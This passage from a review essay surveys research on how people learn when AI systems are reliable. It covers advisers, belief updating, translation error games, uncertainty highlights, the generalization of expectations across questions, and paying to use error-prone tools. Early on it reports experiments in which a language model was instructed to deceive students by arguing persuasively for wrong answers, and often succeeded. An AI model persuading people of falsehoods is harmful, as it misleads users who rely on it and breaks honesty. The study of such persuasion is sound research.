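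Conversations persuaded more people than hints did, but on the researchers' main measure, the adviser's good record helped both about equally. Students may therefore have simply learned whether the adviser's answers were a good guide, without building a relationship through conversation.

Jones and colleagues' results suggest that trust mostly started high and fell when people saw errors. The researchers had expected people to start out wary and gain trust in good advisers. In Experiment 1, counting only conversations in which the adviser disagreed with the student, the unhelpful adviser's success rate fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth, and the mixed adviser's fell from 77% to 54%. The helpful adviser's rose from 80% to 95%, so people also gained some trust.

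Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers. All participants got feedback, and the researchers did not tell them which kind of adviser they had, though 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 correctly identified it as an AI. GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people in the fifth conversation when it had argued for the right answer in the first four, compared with 55% when its record was mixed. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A good record may have helped GPT-5 more because people expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person, or because the human advisers often could not explain the correct answer well.

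Prior knowledge can partly replace feedback. Across the four experiments, people who were 90% confident in their first answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept the language model's argument when it was true than when it was false. At 50% confidence, the difference was about 1 point. People were therefore worst at telling true arguments from false ones on the questions where they most needed advice.

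Students' opinions of the advisers did not always match their behaviour. In Experiment 2, without feedback, they rated how often the adviser was wrong, giving the helpful adviser 3.0 and the other two 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. Yet about nine in ten students in every group switched answers on the last question. They seem to have noticed something wrong with the less accurate advisers but relied on them anyway. Even with feedback, students rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations for the errors, although the researchers had told the model to deceive students.

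These persuasion rates may not apply to everyday use, because an ordinary chatbot is not meant to argue for false answers. The advisers' errors were also not concentrated in any particular subject, so the experiments test whether people learn how often an adviser is wrong, which is simpler than learning which subjects it gets wrong.

### Beliefs that do not move

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave one simulated assistant a different accuracy on each of three tasks. It was right 30% of the time about whether sentences were grammatical, 60% when planning a day trip, and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each of the 240 participants did ten rounds of each task, with the tasks in varying order. In every round, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated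 how likely the AI was to be right next time.

People carried part of their estimate of the AI's accuracy from one task to the next, even though the first task was no guide to its accuracy on the second. For every 10 points higher their estimate was at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. If the three tasks are treated as broad regions of an error map, experience in one region changed people's beliefs about another.

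The researchers compared people's estimates with Bayes' rule, which specifies how much a belief should change in response to evidence. If someone's first estimate is *p* and they hold it as firmly as if it came from *S* earlier observations, then after *c* correct answers and *w* wrong ones their estimate should be

*(Sp + c) / (S + c + w)*

The researchers estimated *S* by asking people beforehand what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Someone who starts at 60% with *S* = 10 and sees one wrong answer should lower their estimate to 6/11, or about 55%. On average, people changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under the rule, which in this example would take them to about 57%.

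An average change of half the expected amount can come from very different behaviour. One person might change their estimate by half the expected amount every time, while another changes it by the full amount half the time and otherwise leaves it alone. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* to distinguish these possibilities, and found that 67.3% of the 7,200 estimates were unchanged from the one before.

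Biswas and colleagues used a slope to measure how much people changed their estimates, where 1 means as much as Bayes' rule requires. The slope was 0.49 for all the estimates the researchers could compare with the rule, but 0.95 for those that changed. People were more likely to change their estimate when the result was more surprising, for example when an AI they considered reliable made a mistake.

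This does not prove that people reason almost perfectly once they decide to reconsider, because leaving out the unchanged estimates also removes the weakest reactions, which raises the slope. People may also leave an estimate unchanged when their belief has shifted. Someone who goes from 60% to 58% may not move the slider because the change seems too small to report, and people may get tired of answering the same question 30 times.

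Some people never changed their estimate in any of the 30 rounds. Their first estimates were about as far from the AI's true accuracy as everyone else's, at roughly 30 percentage points. By the end of a task, they were still off by 30 points on average, while people who had changed their estimates at least once were off by 21. Both groups saw equally surprising results on average, so neither good first estimates nor a lack of evidence explains why some people never changed theirs.

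The reanalysis distinguishes three ways learning from feedback can fail: a person's stated belief may not change, may change too little, or may change without affecting what they do. Each may call for a different remedy. For cases when beliefs do not change, Biswas and colleagues suggest testing other ways to present the evidence, such as a running total of the AI's successes and failures. If beliefs change but decisions don't, users may need help applying their new beliefs to their decisions. The researchers did not test these remedies.

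In the original experiment, people who thought the AI was more accurate were more likely to let it answer. In Jones and colleagues' study, however, students who got no feedback rated the advisers differently but relied on them equally. These students were unsure of their own answer and faced a persuasive argument, which may have mattered more than a vague suspicion about the adviser. A researcher who recorded only beliefs would miss this failure, and decisions alone would not show whether people had failed to notice the errors or had noticed them and not acted.

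## What users believe about errors in speech translation

People can learn to doubt a source of bad advice if they find out when it was wrong, but users of machine translation often don't find out. Someone who doesn't know French can tell whether an English translation of a French recording is fluent, but not whether it is correct.

Users who don't know the source language may miss a translation error even when it makes the English awkward. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, showed 452 museum visitors short Spanish messages with English translations and asked which of two pictures matched each message. Some translations were clumsy, such as "bristle instrument" for a string instrument. Others were readable but wrong, such as "write letters" where the Spanish speaker had stepped on letters. Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed both kinds of error,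 while those who knew some Spanish noticed only the clumsy wording. Those who knew none noticed neither, although English speakers who checked the materials beforehand could spot the clumsy sentences.

Translation also lacks a clear line between right and wrong outputs, because what counts as an error depends on what the reader needs. A sentence with a mistranslated adjective may be good enough for a reader who only wants a date. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, therefore count a translation as wrong when it leads to a wrong answer to a particular question.

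### The translation game

The researchers built a game in which players pay to replace translations they distrust. Each round has four steps:

1. The player gets a French passage as separate audio sentences, a machine translation of each sentence into English, and a multiple-choice question in English.
2. The player chooses which sentences, if any, a professional should translate again. The game replaces these with correct translations.
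3. A question-answering program reads the resulting English passage and picks an answer.
4. The player gains points if the answer is right and loses 6 points if it is wrong.

Whisper, a speech system released in 2022, produced the translations. Mistral-7B, a small language model, answered the questions, because players might know some answers without reading the passage. The researchers used only questions that Mistral-7B got right from a correct English text, so they could attribute any wrong answer to the translation.

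A right answer is worth 12 points, minus a share for each sentence replaced. In a four-sentence passage, it earns 12 points with no replacements, 9 with one, 6 with two, and nothing if the player replaces all four. The researchers score each round by its *simple regret*:

*regret = highest possible reward − reward earned*

If one of the four sentences contains an error that spoils the answer, the best possible result is 9 points. A player who replaces that sentence and one other earns 6, a regret of 3, while a player who misses the error loses 6, a regret of 15. If regret falls over the game, Han and colleagues conclude that the player's mental model is improving.

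The game had 16 passages about sports or science. In 11, mostly about sports, a translation error led to a wrong answer. The other five, mostly about science, needed no replacements. The 45 players came from Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. A third of them had no aid, a third saw a transcription of the French, and a third saw suspected errors highlighted in the English.

### Who improved and what they noticed

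Overall, players' scores and their share of correct answers rose during the game, and regret fell. The trend varied with how well players knew French.

| Knowledge of French | Players | Average final score | Questions answered correctly | Regret over the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 13 | 38.5 | 64% | Rose |
| Intermediate | 18 | 40.5 | 68% | Fell fastest |
| Fluent | 14 | 57.0 | 70% | Fell |

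Fluent players may have improved less than intermediate ones because they did well from the start. Basic players tended to replace more sentences as the game went on, which protected them from the penalty but lost them points. Fluent players finished with significantly higher scores than the other two groups, whose scores did not differ much.

The way the researchers grouped players may account for some of this pattern. They started with players' ratings of their own French, then moved some players up or down depending on how closely their judgments of translation quality matched those of xCOMET, an automatic scoring model. A player could therefore enter a higher group by being good at spotting bad translations, which makes it harder to tell how much knowing French helped on its own.

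The researchers also compared four types of error. Regret fell most steeply for incomplete or unnatural English, and for errors caused by noisy recordings or similar-sounding words. Players improved least on rare words and names, but basic and intermediate players had their lowest average regret on these errors, so they may have been suspicious of names from the start. In written reflections, players most often mentioned unnaturally literal translations.

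Errors related to the topic were the hardest. Average regret was highest for these errors and fell little, even though players knew every passage was about sports or science. Han and colleagues suggest that players had trouble recognizing the topic. Another difficulty is that a topic belongs to a whole passage, so a player who has learned that the system does badly on sports still has to work out which sentence to replace.

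There were only 11 faulty passages, so each of these trends depends on a few examples. The cues may also be less useful with newer systems. If a system writes fluent English even when it has misheard the speaker, users who look for odd wording will miss its errors.

### Transcriptions and highlights

The transcription showed the French words the system had recognized. If one was wrong, a player who could read French might see where the translation had gone wrong. xCOMET highlighted the parts of the English that it classified as errors.

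| Aid | Basic: score | Intermediate: score | Fluent: score | All: score | All: questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6 | 30.0 | 71.0 | 46.9 | 65% |
| Transcription | 34.0 | 56.7 | 54.2 | 49.8 | 68% |
| Highlights | 41.8 | 34.1 | 43.0 | 38.5 | 70% |

Players with highlights got the most questions right but had the lowest average score, because they often replaced any sentence with a highlight in it. Judging from the averages, they had replaced about half of the passage on questions they answered correctly, compared with about a third for players without an aid.

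Han and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it was over-reliance on the highlights and under-reliance on the translation system. Players followed the highlighter's warnings even where the translation was good enough for the question. A highlight could also mark a real error that had nothing to do with the question, so following every highlight was a poor strategy even when the highlighter was right.

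The advantage of transcriptions comes entirely from intermediate players. Basic and fluent players scored lower with transcriptions than without an aid. Fluent players may have read the text instead of listening closely to the recording, while basic players may not have known enough French to use it. The researchers tested the aids statistically only among intermediate players, for whom transcriptions clearly raised scores and highlights made no significant difference. Each average within a group comes from only four to seven people, so the result supports transcriptions only for people with some French.

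Highlights may be even less useful to people who cannot read the marked text. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked 73 English speakers who knew little Spanish whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbour. Each participant decided once without help and again with one of four aids.

| Aid | Correct decisions with the aid | Changed a right decision to a wrong one | Kept a wrong decision |
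|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors in the Spanish | 65% | 10% | 26% |
| A language model's comments | 69% | 13% | 18% |
| The Spanish translated back into English | 72% | 7% | 21% |
| Questions answered from the original and from the back-translation | 77% | 8% | 15% |

Every aid except highlighting significantly improved people's decisions. The two most successful aids let people compare English with English. People kept wrong decisions most often when they were shown highlights, possibly because a coloured Spanish phrase gave them little reason to change their minds.

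### Does unmarked text look safe?

Highlights could also do harm by making people trust unmarked sentences too much. Some extra trust is reasonable. Suppose 20% of sentences are wrong, and a highlighter marks 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. Among 100 sentences, 80 will be unmarked, and 8 of those will be wrong. The risk of error in an unmarked sentence is then 10% instead of 20%, but a reader who assumes that unmarked sentences have been checked and approved will treat it as zero.

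In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found this kind of reaction to warnings on false news headlines. In one experiment, people would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines when no headline carried a stamp. When most false headlines carried a "FALSE" stamp, people would consider sharing 36.2% of the unstamped false ones. The effect disappeared when the researchers also stamped most true headlines "TRUE", which made it clear that nobody had checked the unstamped ones.

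*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that labelling AI-generated images made people more likely to believe misleading claims illustrated with unlabelled, human-made images. It notes that Altay and Gilardi found no such effect for AI labels on headlines.

Han and colleagues' results do not show whether highlights made players miss more errors in unmarked sentences. Players who saw highlights replaced too many sentences, but the published figures do not separate marked sentences from unmarked ones. To test this, researchers would need to compare how many errors players with and without highlights missed in the sentences that the highlights left unmarked.

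*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to such a test. In the main experiment, 24 professional translators corrected machine translations from English into Dutch or Italian. Some saw no highlights. Others saw highlights from xCOMET, highlights based on the translation system's own uncertainty, or highlights on text that other professionals had changed. The researchers measured how much of the unmarked text each group with highlights changed, and how much of the same text the group without highlights changed.

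| Text left unmarked by the highlights | Changed by translators with highlights | Changed by translators without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch, biomedical | 5–7% | 8–9% |
| Dutch, social media | 7–11% | 15–17% |
| Italian, biomedical | 5–11% | 2% |
| Italian, social media | 13–18% | 4–7% |

The Dutch figures are consistent with highlights making unmarked text look safe, but the Italian figures show the opposite pattern. Only three translators worked under each combination of language and highlighting, so personal editing habits could explain much of the difference. Translators may also rewrite acceptable sentences, so not every change corrects an error.

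Serious errors that the researchers planted in the text give a more direct test. Translators with highlights fixed 60–63% of these errors, compared with 44% for those without. In four cases, one kind of highlighting missed a planted error in both languages. Translators who saw that highlighting still fixed the error more often than those without highlights in three of these cases. In the fourth, they fixed it less often (50% compared with 100%). So highlights did not generally cause these translators to overlook unmarked errors. Some said that once they noticed errors the highlights had missed, they ignored the highlights and checked every sentence.

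Most people who ask a chatbot about medicine cannot check the unmarked text themselves, as professionals can. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people difficult medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Highlighting the words the model was uncertain about made people agree with its answers more often, without reliably making them more accurate. People may have trusted the unmarked words, but the study measured agreement with whole answers. They may instead have trusted the system more because it showed its uncertainty.

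*SpanUQ* (2026) warns that a method that measures uncertainty in a language model's output will give its lowest uncertainty scores to false claims that the model repeats every time, so some of the most misleading claims may remain unmarked. The paper recommends against any interface design that suggests someone has verified the unmarked text.

### Beliefs and guesses

A player in the translation game may replace a sentence without believing that it is wrong. Suppose the player doubts only one sentence in a four-sentence passage, and let *p* be the chance that it would spoil the answer. Keeping it earns on average

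*12(1 − p) − 6p = 12 − 18p points*

Replacing the sentence earns 9 points, so a player who wants the most points should replace it whenever *p* is above one in six. Basic players may therefore have replaced many sentences out of caution or uncertainty, rather than because of a false belief about where the system fails.

Players can also get most questions right by guessing. If every passage had four sentences and 11 of the 16 passages had exactly one harmful error, a player who always replaced two sentences at random would get about 66% of the questions right and score 30 points on average. The real players got 68% right and scored 45. The passages may not have fitted this pattern exactly, but the comparison suggests that scores reflect players' skill much better than the share of right answers does. Intermediate players without an aid got 60% right and scored 30 points, no better than this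 random strategy.

The museum study also suggests that people can rely on a translation without believing it. Visitors who knew little Spanish were less confident in their choices than those who knew it well, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that these visitors relied on bad translations because they had no way to assess them. If so, telling such users that translations contain errors may not help much unless they also have a way to check them.

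Asking players how likely each sentence was to be wrong would help show whether they expected an error or were just being cautious. *Ouvia* (2026) collects similar ratings. People record a message and rate how much they trust a Portuguese translation they cannot read, and a bilingual person separately checks the translation.

Even accurate ratings would not show that players had learned where the system tends to fail. A fluent player can hear that a translation is wrong without having any general belief about the system, just as players of Stall Catchers could reject bad advice without knowing the pattern behind it. Players could also improve during the game by learning the scoring rules or noticing that most passages contain a harmful error. In a stricter test, players would hear the French recording and predict whether the system will translate it correctly before seeing any English. They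 would have to rely on what they had learned about noise, names and topics, because no awkward wording would reveal the error.

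## Where people expect language models to succeed

People deciding whether to ask a chatbot a question have to predict how well it will answer, and they base that prediction partly on how they have seen it answer other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected almost 19,000 of these predictions to find out how people generalize from one answer to another.

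### The human generalization function

Let *b(x | f)* be a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that the language model *f* will answer question *x* correctly. The person then sees how *f* answered a different question, *x′*. The *human generalization function* gives their new belief about *x*, written *b(x | x′, f)*. The change in belief is

*Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)*

Someone who gives a model a 60% chance of solving an algebra problem might raise this to 75% after seeing it solve a physics problem, so *Δ* is 0.15. Seeing it answer a question about Japanese literature might leave the estimate at 60%. The function describes how people extend an error map from the few answers they have seen to other questions.

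A benchmark gives every model the same questions, so a model that can answer everything another can, and more, scores at least as high. In ordinary use, people choose the questions based on what they believe about the model. Vafa and colleagues argue that the best model is the one whose successes people can predict most reliably.

### Collecting the predictions

The researchers took 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks. MMLU supplied 57 subjects, including mathematics, literature and law, and BIG-Bench Hard supplied 22 tasks that its designers had chosen because language models found them difficult. Participants on Prolific estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. Each person did this for 15 pairs of questions. The survey did not name any model.

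In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most people did not change their estimates. To find more informative pairs, the researchers used a *bandit* method, which tries different options and gradually favours those that work. They ran the survey in seven stages, and after each one they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs. They drew most pairs for the next stage from the top tenth of its predictions and the rest from elsewhere.

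In one pair, people saw a model correctly answer a textbook economics question about income, spending and saving. This made them more confident that it could work out a sum of small whole numbers whose answer is −3. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, got the economics question right and the sum wrong.

Some participants explained their estimates. One wrote, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question", and another, "This question is just math, it should know". A third thought the model had a database of previously answered questions. So people generalized partly from how hard the questions seemed and partly from ideas about how computers work.

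### Predicting when beliefs change

The researchers trained several programs on 18,480 of the responses to predict whether seeing one answer would change a person's belief about another question. They then tested the programs against the majority response for 492 new question pairs, each judged by at least eight people. In 43% of these pairs, the majority changed their beliefs after seeing the first answer.

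Each score below is an AUC, the probability that a program ranks a randomly chosen pair that changed beliefs above a randomly chosen pair that did not. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Method of prediction | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whether the first answer was right | 0.60 |
| The same, plus whether both questions come from the same task | 0.69 |
| GPT-4, given ten examples | 0.64 |
| Llama-2 13B, trained on the survey | 0.79 |
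| BERT, trained on the survey | 0.81 |

BERT did better than much larger models, but the comparison with GPT-4 is uneven because GPT-4 saw ten examples and BERT saw thousands. The test pairs may also have been unusually easy to predict. The researchers drew two thirds of them from the 1% that BERT had rated most likely to change beliefs and one third from the 1% it had rated least likely, so the score is weak evidence of performance on the pairs in between.

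BERT's predictions also suggest that people learn more from failures than from successes. Across 10,000 random pairs, the average predicted probability that a belief would change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Both figures are probably too high for random pairs, because many pairs in the training data were chosen to change beliefs, but the survey responses showed the same asymmetry. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to affect beliefs about a complex chemistry question, while a wrong answer was more likely to lower them.

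### How a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models that can both do arithmetic. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who tries the weaker model correctly concludes that it can only do arithmetic, but after seeing the stronger one solve a multivariable problem, the user wrongly assumes that it can do all of mathematics.

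| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (40 questions) | 40 right | 40 right |
| Single-variable calculus (30) | 0 right | 0 right |
| Multivariable calculus (30) | 0 right | 30 right |
| What the user gives it | Arithmetic only | Everything |
| Result for the user | 40 right, 0 wrong | 70 right, 30 wrong |

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *c* points, a user scores 40 with the weaker model and 70 − 30*c* with the stronger one. The stronger model is better if *c* is below 1, but if *c* is 9, the user scores −200 with it. A user who knew which questions the stronger model gets wrong would score 70 at any value of *c* by not using it for them.

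The researchers also prove that a reversal is possible whenever one model can answer everything another can, as long as the stronger model makes some mistakes and the weaker one gets something right. In the proof, someone gives the stronger model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only a question it gets right. The proof does not establish how often reversals happen.

To look for evidence of it, the researchers tested eight models on 500 sampled pairs of questions. They did not survey people about each model. Instead, they used BERT and average survey responses to estimate what people would believe after seeing the model's first answer, then compared that belief with whether its second answer was right. Write *y* = 1 for a right answer and *y* = 0 for a wrong one. The score for a belief *b* is

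*yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)*

Confidence earns points when the model is right, and doubt earns points when it is wrong. The number *α* sets how much the wrong answers count. A user for whom errors are *α* times as important should use the model only when *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*), the same rule that applies to moderators who weigh false alarms against correct reports. The researchers rescale the average score to lie between 0 and 1. These are the results for five of the eight models:

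| Model | Use above 50% | Use above 90% | Use above 95% | Use above 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Mistral Instruct 7B | 0.517 | 0.393 | 0.387 | 0.384 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds and lowest at 99%, though the reversal is small. At 99%, almost all the weight falls on the model's wrong answers, so the score is close to people's average doubt that the model would answer those questions correctly. The scores imply that people would give GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong, compared with roughly 61% for Alpaca. With a second scoring method, GPT-4 was still best at 95% and became worst only at 99%.

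The score also does not simulate a cautious user's choices. Someone who requires 99% confidence would not use a model they gave a 62% chance of answering correctly, but the score still counts that belief. The results show that people would be slightly more overconfident in GPT-4 than in a weaker model when each is wrong, but they do not directly measure how many wrong answers cautious users would get.

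All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, and no one appears to have repeated the comparison with models from 2025 or 2026. Newer models get more of these questions right, so using them for everything is less risky. If a model is right 98% of the time, a user who gives it every question comes out ahead unless an error does at least 49 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If errors are more harmful than that, the user needs to know where the model is likely to be wrong. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that a model can be very good on average but still hard to use productively if its reliability is uneven and users cannot tell where it is weak.

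Real users also know which model they are using and have heard how good it is, and a survey about an unnamed model cannot measure how this affects their judgments. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) had 162 people work on three tasks with GPT or Claude models, and varied the models' described capability independently of their actual capability. People's ratings followed the description more closely than the model's performance.

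### Estimating perceived ability

A belief that a model will fail on a question can come from a low opinion of the model or from thinking the question is hard. *Item response theory*, which test designers use to analyse exam results, separates the two. In a common version, a person with ability *a* answers a question of difficulty *d* correctly with probability

*P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))*

The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is 1 higher. With results from enough people and questions, researchers can estimate every *a* and *d*.

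Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, applied the theory to what people believe about others' scores. Their model is

*x = f(a − d)*

where *x* is the number of right answers in a set and *f* turns the difference between ability and difficulty into a score, with some random variation. If *x* is the score that one person expects another to get, *a* and *d* become the ability and difficulty that the first person perceives.

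The researchers had 203 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated how many of the 12 questions they had got right, and how many an "AI system" or another person had got right. Two thirds of the participants then saw the true scores. The AI answers came from language models that the researchers had chosen to match the human players' accuracy in each subject.

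On average, participants who never saw the true scores expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right than they did, and another person to get 0.8 more. Feedback reduced the difference, but after 16 sets people still rated accurate AI players about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate humans.

For participants who got feedback on an accurate player, the fitted model estimates how much more able they thought the other player was than themselves.

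| Subject | Another person's perceived advantage | The AI's perceived advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.79 | 1.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.75 | 1.69 |
| Art history | 0.83 | 1.63 |
| Video games | 0.38 | 1.19 |

For cities, a typical participant rated another person's chance of answering correctly 16 points higher than their own, and the AI's 27 points higher than their own. Language models have improved so much since the experiment in January 2023 that it would now be reasonable to expect one to beat most people at trivia.

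The experiment also tested whether people formed a separate opinion of each subject. A version of the model with four abilities predicted their estimates better than one with a single ability, so they noticed strengths and weaknesses. They thought the AI's abilities were much more closely linked than another person's, but the real links were similar. After one round with a weak AI player, people lowered their estimates for all four subjects, even though their first estimates for video games and mathematics had already been too low. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias.

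The amount of evidence people saw may explain why this seems to conflict with the survey by Vafa and colleagues. In that survey, for most random pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's beliefs about the other. But participants saw one answer at a time, while trivia players saw a score for 12. A single answer about cities may shift a belief about mathematics too little for anyone to report, while a dozen may shift it noticeably. Biswas and colleagues also found carry-over between tasks after ten rounds of experience. Once the researchers accounted for what people believed about the assistant's accuracy, its actual accuracy on one task did not predict people's first estimate for the next.

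People also start with different expectations. Biswas and colleagues measured how inclined their participants were to trust automation in general. For each extra point on the five-point scale, people's first estimate of the assistant's accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher.

### Easy failures and hard successes

Item response theory also explains why a mistake on an easy question should damage someone's reputation more than a mistake on a hard one. Suppose a student is equally likely to be strong (*a* = 1) or weak (*a* = −1). An easy question has *d* = −2 and a hard one has *d* = 1.

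| | Strong student is right | Weak student is right | Chance the student is strong after a right answer | Chance the student is strong after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 95% | 73% | 57% | 15% |
| Hard question | 50% | 12% | 81% | 36% |

A mistake on the easy question lowers the chance that the student is strong from 50% to 15%, while one on the hard question lowers it only to 36%. Success on the hard question is also better evidence of ability than success on the easy one.

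This reasoning fails if questions that are easy for people are not easy for the model. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and its mistakes were unrelated to how many people got each problem wrong. A mistake on a problem people found easy was therefore no stronger a sign of poor ability than a mistake on one they found hard.

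People judged ChatGPT by how hard problems are for humans. In an experiment, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's performance and 222 predicted a random person's. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who got a problem wrong, participants lowered their estimate of another person's chance of getting it right by 6.5 points and of ChatGPT's by 3.2. They then saw the result on one other problem. A failure lowered their estimates more if that problem was easy for people, and a success raised them more if it was hard.

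People can end up using AI for the wrong tasks when they judge its abilities by how hard the tasks are for humans. In another experiment, participants assigned easy and hard problems to either humans or an AI. Humans got 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones right, while the AI got 66% of each kind right. The best policy was to give humans the easy problems and the AI the hard ones, which averaged 72%, compared with 66% for using the AI for everything.

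After 60 decisions with feedback, 34% of participants chose the AI for everything when it had a name and a humanlike style, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". The share who chose the best policy was 55% with the humanlike AI and 73% with the black box. Removing the humanlike features may have made people less likely to assume that an AI good at hard problems is also good at easy ones.

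Dreyfuss and Raux also tested how people react to errors by Dewey, a real chatbot for parents. They showed about 900 current or expecting parents useless answers to other users' questions. Half saw misunderstandings a person might make, like answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install it. The other half saw stranger ones, like recommending baby food instead. Later, 49% of the first group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of the second. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so some people who rejected it over a strange mistake gave up a good source of advice.

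People may expect AI to make the same choices as humans, as well as to find the same tasks difficult. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted which choices GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf. On average, their predictions were closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

How hard a question is for people can help predict whether a language model will answer it correctly. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found that, across several families of models, questions that are easy for people are also easier for the models. But even the larger models made mistakes on easy questions. Someone who relies on human difficulty would therefore often be right about which questions are riskier, but wrong to assume that the easy ones are safe.

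### Paying to use a tool that makes mistakes

If mistakes on easy tasks lower people's opinion of an AI more than mistakes on hard tasks do, they should also make people less willing to use it. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, with 577 US adults and a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions.

1. Each participant saw ten attempts by the tool to reproduce a sketch, and earned 10 cents for each correct prediction of whether it would succeed. The diagrams had from three to seven boxes, and half of them included a complication such as a fork.
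2. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Afterwards, participants saw a summary of the results.
3. Participants then saw new sketches and bid for the chance to use the tool on each one. They would write the instructions themselves and earn 50 cents if the tool produced the right diagram.

The computer drew a random price for each sketch, and participants paid it only if their bid was at least as high. This rule rewards honest bids. Someone who thinks they have a 60% chance of success expects to earn 30 cents, so they should be willing to pay any price up to 30 cents, but no more.

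| Errors seen (of 10) | Average bid | Chance of success implied by the bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 54% |
| 3 | 24 cents | 48% |
| 5 | 21 cents | 42% |

As expected, participants used the tool less when it made more errors, but the drop was small. When the tool's success rate in the demonstration fell from 90% to 50%, the chance of success implied by participants' bids fell by 12 points. Participants may have discounted the demonstration because they would be writing their own instructions. Cautious people may also bid less than a gamble is worth.

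The type of error made no statistically significant difference to how much people bid. People who saw errors on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who saw them on complex diagrams bid 25 cents. After adjustment and rounding, the difference was 1 cent. Seeing several errors instead of one did not make the type matter more.

The type of error may still have an effect. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of about 5 cents, and the margin of error allows for a true difference of about 3 cents, as large as the effect of seeing three errors instead of one. Two other results suggest that easy errors matter more. They lowered people's general expectations of AI more than hard errors did, on questions such as whether it makes them more productive. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors also bid less than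 those who saw five hard ones.

Average bids could also hide what people learned. Suppose one person learns that the tool fails on simple diagrams, and bids 10 cents for those and 40 cents for complex ones. Another learns the opposite and reverses the bids. If half the sketches are simple and half complex, both people bid 25 cents on average. The real experiment had two easier sketches, four of medium difficulty and two harder ones, so such differences could cancel out there too. Separate bids for simple and complex sketches would show whether people had learned where the tool fails, but the published results give only averages over all the sketches.

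### Do people generalize from surprising failures?

The diagram experiment is compatible with the finding that easy mistakes lower people's estimates more, because it measured something different. Dreyfuss and Raux asked for estimates after a single result, when people had few clues other than the problem's difficulty. Participants in the diagram experiment saw ten results and a summary. Someone who knows that a tool succeeded seven times out of ten has less need to infer its ability from the kind of mistakes it made.

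The easy and hard diagrams may also have been too similar in difficulty. A person could draw even the most complex one with a little time, so an error on it may have seemed almost as surprising as an error on a simple chain of boxes. Dewey's strange answers were much harder to excuse, and parents who saw them were less likely to choose the chatbot. The evidence supports the claim that people react strongly to some surprising failures, but not that errors on easier tasks generally reduce use more.

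A third experiment also gives little support to such a rule. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examined cases where the AI contradicted something a person was nearly certain of and the person barely changed their mind. In these cases, the person probably thought the AI had made an obvious mistake. On the next task, people moved towards or away from the AI's recommendation in 10.7% of these cases, compared with 22.0% of other cases. But adjusting for other factors, such as which people were involved, reduced the difference to less than 1 percentage point, which was not statistically significant.

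Anthis and colleagues suggest that surprise matters less once people understand where a tool fails. People rely on a calculator without hesitation because they know what it can do, even though it is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at conversation. In the diagram experiment, both error patterns were easy to notice because the diagrams appeared in order of complexity and all the errors fell at one end.

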